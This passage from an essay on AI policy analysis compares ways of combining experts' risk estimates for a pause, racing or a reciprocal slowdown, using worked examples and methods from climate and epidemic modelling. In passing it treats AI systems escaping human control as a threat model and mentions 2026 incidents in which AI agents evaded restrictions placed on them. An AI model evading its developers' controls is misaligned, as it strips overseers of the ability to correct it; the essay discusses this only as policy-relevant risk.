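This gives experts an opportunity to exaggerate, because rewards for accuracy work only for the policy that the government adopts. In Panel One, the average risk is 18.25% under a pause and 20.875% under a race, which favours a pause. If B answered 24% for a pause instead of 18.5%, the average for a pause would rise to 21% and the government would race. It would then never observe the outcome of a pause, so B's inflated answer could never count against B's record.

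Researchers can test some of the beliefs behind the estimates instead. In 2025, the organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to measure how much access to language models improved people's laboratory skills, and forecasters predicted the result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the findings. They also said that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they would expect an outbreak to be twice as likely. A trial can measure how much AI improves people's success, but it can't check whether an outbreak would then be twice as likely.

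After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions, their risk estimates fell within a notably narrower range. Comparable evidence about a pause is harder to get, because nobody can randomly assign some countries to stop developing AI. But researchers could test more specific questions, such as whether inspectors can detect a hidden training run, or how quickly a trailing company catches up when the leader delays a release. Experts who disagreed about a pause because they disagreed on one of those questions might then agree more.

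### Who knows what a policy would do

To estimate the risk under a pause, an expert has to know how dangerous AI is and how companies, voters and foreign governments would respond. Few people know both. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of whether China would honour a treaty. Officials may know a lot about treaties, but many of the national security specialists complained that their own community lacked technical expertise and relied on AI companies' claims.

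Even experts in the right field can be poor forecasters. The superforecasters predicted the result of the laboratory trial more accurately than the specialists in biosecurity or virology did. That was one trial, and its outcome depended on how well novices would use AI as well as on biology. But it is a reason not to assume that the people who understand a danger best are also the best at predicting what would change it.

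Taking risk shares from one group and multipliers from the other would bring back the problem of experts X and Y. A government could instead let researchers and officials question each other first, then ask every participant to estimate the risk under each policy. The researchers would hear why a treaty might fail, and the officials why an AI system might escape control. Each person's estimates would then draw on both kinds of knowledge, and the analyst could average them without guessing which researcher's risk shares to combine with which official's multipliers.

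## Keeping the experts' views separate

Averaging policy-conditional estimates gives a coherent ranking of policies, but it can conceal how strongly some experts object to the result. In Panel One, a pause has the lowest average risk, at 18.25%, although expert B thinks it would nearly double the danger. An analyst could instead work out which policy is best according to each expert's estimates before combining them. If it is the same policy for every expert, the government can adopt it without deciding whom to believe. Otherwise, the government at least knows that its choice depends on whose view of AI is right.

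### The argument from climate policy

Researchers who advise on climate policy have argued for this approach since the 1990s. Keith (1996) wrote in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that analysts who have difficulty combining expert opinion should take it as a warning to try a different kind of analysis, not as a reason to look for a better formula.

Keith argues that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Nine out of ten experts might agree because the evidence is strong or because they all trained in the same few departments, and an average treats them as nine separate votes either way. Averaging AI experts' estimates has the same problem, since whoever invites the experts decides how many are worried and how many are sceptical.

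Averaging also makes more sense when experts disagree about a quantity than when they disagree about how events will unfold. Suppose two experts agree that a treaty would delay dangerous AI, but one expects a delay of two years and the other expects four. Three years is a reasonable compromise and might be right. But if one expert thinks AI systems will escape human control and the other thinks they will obey a dictator, any compromise between the two accounts would describe a world that neither expert expects.

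Keith also objects that climate analysts too often worked as if they were preparing tools for "a benevolent world dictator" who would weigh all the costs and benefits at once. Such a ruler would need one probability for everything, but no such ruler exists, and AI policy has no single decision-maker either. A legislator drafting a law on testing, a diplomat negotiating with China and a company board deciding whether to release a model face different choices, so each needs to know different things about the experts' views. Keith found that narrower analyses give more robust results and depend less on combined opinions.

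Keith did not rule out averaging, and wrote only that the alternatives are "usually more appropriate". Averaging is easiest to defend when experts share a model and disagree about a number in it. The US Climate Change Science Program says in *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty in Decisionmaking* (2009) that the method of combining experts' views makes little difference when the ranges they consider likely overlap a good deal. When the experts belong to schools of thought with little overlap, the program advises analysts to run the whole analysis once for each school. A deep disagreement sometimes has almost no effect on the best policy and is sometimes critical to it, and a combined figure doesn't show which is the case.

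M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, the lead author of that guidance, returned to the question in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). In a talk based on the paper, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan recommends showing the range of experts' judgments instead of combining them. If the experts use very different models, the combined result "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment".

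Morgan is firmest about non-linear models, in which equal changes to an input can have very unequal effects. For example, suppose a sea wall can withstand a rise of one metre, and one expert expects the sea to rise by 20 centimetres while another expects 120. A planner who used the average, 70 centimetres, would expect the wall to hold, even though one expert expects a flood. The planner could avoid this mistake by working out the flood risk for each expert's estimate before averaging.

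Morgan also warns that some subjects have no experts in the relevant sense. People can know a great deal about a topic and still have no basis for predicting it, and this becomes more likely as questions move from natural science towards human behaviour. One such question is how a rival government would respond to an American pause. Keeping the answers separate stops one poorly informed answer from distorting the rest, but it doesn't make any of them better informed.

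The separate views should still be given as numbers, because people can mean very different probabilities by the same word. When members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability each would call "likely" varied by a factor of about ten thousand. Two AI experts who both called a catastrophe "unlikely" could easily disagree more than A and B do.

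### The smallest regret in Panel One

A and B disagree on policy. A estimates the risk at 30% with no change, 18% under a pause and 36% under racing, so A would pause. B's estimates are 10%, 18.5% and 5.75%, so B would race. The analyst can just report the conflict, or look for a policy that neither expert would consider a terrible mistake. One method is to calculate each expert's regret for each policy, which is how far the expert's estimate of the risk under that policy exceeds their estimate under the policy they prefer.

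| Panel One | A's regret (points) | B's regret (points) | Largest regret (points) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 4.25 | 12 | 20% |
| Pause | 0 | 12.75 | 12.75 | 18.25% |
| Racing | 18 | 0 | 18 | 20.875% |

A government that wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would make no change. This rule, called *minimax regret*, doesn't require weighting the experts, and it avoids the worst error under either expert's view. But here it selects a policy that neither expert prefers.

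Whatever weights the government uses, averaging the two experts' estimates never makes doing nothing better than both a pause and racing. If it gives A a weight of about 41.5%, all three policies have the same average risk, 18.3%. With more weight on A, a pause has the lowest average risk, and with less, racing does. Doing nothing is attractive only as a hedge between two experts who each think something should be done.

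The rule's choice also depends on which policies are on the list. If nobody had proposed racing, B would prefer no change, and B's regret under a pause would fall from 12.75 points to 8.5. A's regret under no change would still be 12, so the government would choose a pause. Adding racing to the list changes the choice from a pause to no change, even though the government doesn't choose racing. A lobbyist who opposed a pause could exploit this by persuading officials to consider racing, without persuading anyone that it was a good idea.

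### Adding a reciprocal slowdown

A longer list can also help. Suppose the United States and its main rival agree to slow down together and to let inspectors check that both are doing so. In this invented example, the agreement multiplies the risk from loss of control by 0.7 and the risk from a rival's seizure of power by 0.9. The risks are then:

- for A, 28 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.9 = 21.4%
- for B, 1 × 0.7 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.8%

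The average estimate for the slowdown is 15.1%, lower than for any of the other three policies. A's regret is 3.4 points and B's is 3.05, so the largest regret is also much smaller than before. Both experts rank the slowdown second and think it is safer than no change, so a government could prefer it to no change without deciding how much weight to give each expert.

An analyst who began with the average of 20% would have had no reason to look for such a policy. The separate results show that it must reduce the risk from loss of control without increasing the danger that B fears.

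A government that cared only about the most pessimistic estimate for each policy would still choose a pause over the slowdown, because the higher of the two estimates is 18.5% for a pause and 21.4% for the slowdown.

The agreement's advantage also depends on the rival's compliance. If the rival cheated and the risk of its seizing power doubled, B would put the total risk at 18.7%, slightly higher than under a pause. B would prefer no change if the agreement raised the rival risk by as little as 4%. But the agreement would still have the lowest average risk until the rival risk rose by about 47%. A government relying only on the average might therefore accept weak inspections, even though B finds the agreement acceptable only with good ones.

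### Epidemic models that agreed on what to do

Epidemiologists have tried something similar with mathematical models instead of experts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Shea, Runge and colleagues (2020), in *Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management*, urged health agencies to ask modelling groups "what should we do" and not only "what will happen". During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, models had produced wildly different forecasts of the outbreak's size but largely agreed on the best way to limit cases.

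Under their proposal, the agency first states its aims and lists the possible interventions. Each group then independently projects the results of every intervention. The agency circulates the projections without names, so that nobody defers to a famous team, and the groups meet to discuss why their projections differ. Each group then revises its projections alone, with no obligation to agree. If the best intervention depends on some uncertain fact, the agency knows what to research next.

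Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*. Sixteen groups used 17 models to compare four policies over six months for a typical American county of about 100,000 people, where non-essential workplaces had closed in spring 2020. The policies were to keep the workplaces closed, reopen them when new cases fell to 5% of their peak, reopen them two weeks after the peak, or reopen them at once.

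The models' projections of how many people would catch the virus varied widely, but their rankings of the policies were fairly similar. Immediate reopening ranked worst for total infections in every model. In the combined results, the median number of infections was 48,100 if workplaces reopened at once and 8,527 if they stayed closed. The two intermediate policies fell in between, and the order was the same for deaths, peak hospital admissions and the chance of a new outbreak. Agreement among the models was weaker for that last measure than for infections.

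Shea and colleagues had not expected such consistency, given how little anyone knew at the time about how well the interventions worked. They also found that a reliable ranking required fewer models than a reliable estimate of the number of infections, though they don't know whether this is true in general.

The discussion between rounds removed some disagreements that were only about definitions. At first, the groups' counts of days closed varied widely even for the policy of staying closed throughout, because some groups counted from the start of the forecast and others from earlier stay-at-home orders. Once they agreed on a definition, their answers matched. People who give headline estimates for different definitions of catastrophe would probably benefit from a similar discussion.

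The team still combined the models, using linear pooling with equal weights. Unlike a ranking, the pooled projections estimated how likely a county was to run out of hospital beds under each policy. For a county with 200 beds, the chance was 11% if workplaces stayed closed and 34% if they reopened two weeks after the peak, although the median peaks were similar. So a government can inspect the separate results first and then use a pooled figure for each policy.

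AI policy is harder because the 17 COVID-19 models all described the same basic process. People catch the virus from one another, so keeping them apart reduces infections in almost any model. Shea and colleagues found no obvious assumption that would reverse the choice of best policy. Experts A and B disagree about an assumption that does reverse it, which danger is larger. The closest parallel in the COVID-19 study is the economic cost. The order of the policies reversed when they were judged by how many days workplaces stayed closed, and no compromise gave the county both good health and open workplaces. More modelling could not have decided how much economic activity was worth giving up to prevent an infection.

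The researchers could also check their projections against what happened, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes. In 84 real counties that stayed closed, the median number of deaths was 48, while the pooled projection was 73, with a wide range around it.

### Voting on the rankings

When models disagree about the best intervention, an agency can combine their rankings of the interventions instead of their projections. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* (Probert, Nicol and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with averages using four imaginary models. In the example, the agency should take action 1 if the predicted outcome is below 25, and action 2 otherwise. The models predict 0, 200, 10 and 20, so three support action 1. But the average is 57.5, which supports action 2 and isn't close to any of the four predictions.

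Probert and colleagues therefore ranked the interventions under each model and combined the rankings using voting rules from elections. This avoids assuming that "hospitalised cases" means the same thing in every model. They tried four voting rules on 37 models of Ebola and on four models of a hypothetical foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain. In both cases, every rule led to the same choice of intervention as averaging the projections.

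If Panel One's two experts each vote for the policy they think best, pausing and racing tie. The *Borda count*, one of the four rules, also gives points for lower places. With four policies, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. The reciprocal slowdown gets four points, pausing and racing get three each, and no change gets two.

Rankings leave out how much worse one policy is than another, which matters a lot when the outcome is a catastrophe. If the model that predicted 200 were the only one to include a deadly new strain, a government might be right to follow it rather than the other three. As CCSP points out, an outlier may be the only expert who understands the situation.

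### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Some of the disagreement over AI risk may come from forcing two kinds of uncertainty into one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes randomness from ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star while the other two are blank, you could reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But depending on the three sides you haven't seen, anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star.

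Lohn proposes that experts divide their uncertainty into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). *Belief* is C, the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe. *Plausibility* is C + I, which is everything the evidence against a catastrophe has not excluded. For the die, belief in a star is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6.

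Experts with the same headline estimate can differ greatly on this scale. Lohn calculates an ordinary probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance (I). The concerned group's 25% in the adversarial collaboration could therefore come from C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, which would make catastrophe 25% plausible. It could also come from C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. In that case, there would be almost no evidence either way, and catastrophe would be 99.7% plausible.

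Lohn shows how to combine two experts' views by supposing that one is 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. The result depends on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%. If the remainder is all ignorance, meaning that neither has any evidence against catastrophe, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and its plausibility is 100%.

If instead all of the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the two experts partly conflict. We multiply their figures to get three amounts:

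- both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%
- both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%
- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 29%

*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 3/71, or 4.2%. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

The 4.2% is much lower than either expert's own figure. Dempster's rule assumes that the experts have independent evidence, and it counts any figure below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe, so two such figures count against it more strongly than one. Ten experts who each said 20% would get a combined figure of less than one in a million. That would be absurd for AI researchers, who have mostly read the same papers and watched the same systems. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts are interpreting shared evidence. For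 these two experts, with no ignorance, it gives 17.4%.

Depending on the analyst's assumptions, answers of 15% and 20% can produce a combined belief of 3%, 4.2%, 17.4% or 32%. Lohn acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming that the rules give such different results, and that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities because they have had less practice. The main aim is to communicate the risk better. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

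A government could not tell from the answers to these questions whether to pause. Expert A could give the same three numbers in Panel One, where A mainly fears loss of control, as in Panel Two, where A mainly fears a rival. The difference would show only if A gave three numbers for each mechanism and another set for each policy. Lohn's brief does not divide the risk this way.

Knowing how ignorant an expert feels could still affect the choice of policy. If two experts both say 10%, but one has hardly any evidence, that expert's estimate may soon change a lot, so a government might prefer a policy it can easily reverse. CCSP generally advises against asking people how uncertain they are about their own probabilities, since a probability already expresses uncertainty. But it makes an exception for a specialist and a relative novice who both say 30%, because a range around each answer would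 show how much new information might change it.

### Policies that do not depend on the probability

A more radical proposal is to stop using the probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance of extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but human extinction has no such record. Astronomers can use physics to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but no comparable theory predicts technology and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

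Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasters' track records could show whom to trust. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better using a common logarithmic score, and about a trillion using squared error. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without affecting their record.

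Part of their argument is about legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

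One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that a policy that helps when the risk is negligible should also have to be adequate if the risk is high.

Panel One shows why both requirements matter. Suppose a cheap measure, such as better security at AI companies, reduced the risk from every mechanism by 5% and was worth having for other reasons. It would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, and both experts would welcome it. But A would still put the risk at 28.5%, 10.5 points higher than under a pause. Both experts estimate that the reciprocal slowdown would reduce the risk much more, but it fails the test because slowing AI down has drawbacks and no safety benefit if there is no danger. A government that considered only policies that pass the test would in effect be assuming the risk was low.

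Another reader pointed out that a forecast may already assume precautions. The reader doubted that anyone could define a baseline for AI without precautions, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions would raise the risk, which is a judgment about policy multipliers. An analyst who keeps views separate can include it alongside A's and B's without first deciding whether anyone's probabilities are reliable. Their essay predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents evaded the restrictions placed on them. Those incidents provide some evidence about loss of control, but there is still no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

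### Someone still has to choose

The main objection to keeping the views separate is that it only postpones choosing between them. A government cannot both pause and race, and whichever it does, it acts as if it trusted some experts more than others. Cooke and Goossens, who study how to use expert judgment in formal decisions, distinguish a *census*, which only surveys experts' views, from attempts to reach a political or rational consensus. A list of separate results is a census, and officials may still not know what to do after reading it.

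Decision-makers sometimes have to act before experts agree. During the eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995, they relied on the Classical Model, which weights experts' judgments by how well each expert does on test questions (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). Researchers can ask test questions about a volcano that resemble the real question, but for AI catastrophe they would have to test experts on something else, such as the results of laboratory trials or the abilities of next year's models, and assume that those who did better were also better at judging the risk of extinction.

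A choice does imply weights, as the objection says, but they need not be exact. Once the reciprocal slowdown is available in Panel One, it has the lowest average risk as long as A's weight is between about 17% and 74%. A government would prefer a pause only if it gave A more than 74%, and racing only if it gave B more than 83%. Officials who disagreed about whether A deserved 40% or 60% could still agree on the slowdown. An analyst can calculate these limits only by keeping the experts' estimates separate until the last step.

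With other numbers the limits might be less helpful. Without the slowdown, the choice between a pause and racing changes at a weight of 41.5%, close enough to equal weights that reasonable officials could disagree about it. The separate results do not make that decision easier, but officials can use them to see what they disagree about. It is also up to officials to choose the decision rule, because minimising the average, the largest regret or the most pessimistic estimate reflects different attitudes to risk, and no expert on AI can say which attitude a country ought to have.

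Reporting experts' results separately also carries a political risk, because a minister can quote whichever expert supports a decision already made. Shea and colleagues noted in 2020 that policymakers faced with conflicting models may rely on a single trusted source and overlook useful information from the others. Publishing every expert's result for every policy, along with the weights on experts' views at which the best policy changes, would make selective quoting easier to notice.

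Nobody would read separate policy analyses for 272 experts, so the analyst has to group them into schools of thought, as CCSP suggests. Grouping them by headline estimate could again hide conflicting policy advice. It would be better to group them by the policy their estimates support, and then check how much the members of each group differ.

A government can also choose a first step now and decide the rest when it knows more. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation RAND recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI systems taking over more than half of AI research.

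In Panel One, a government could begin with the reciprocal slowdown and treat A's and B's views as two scenarios. If inspectors found the rival secretly training larger models, the agreement would no longer protect against the danger B fears, and the government would have to reconsider it. If AI systems began to evade their developers' controls more often, A's view would deserve more weight, and a full pause would become the better choice once that weight passed 74%.
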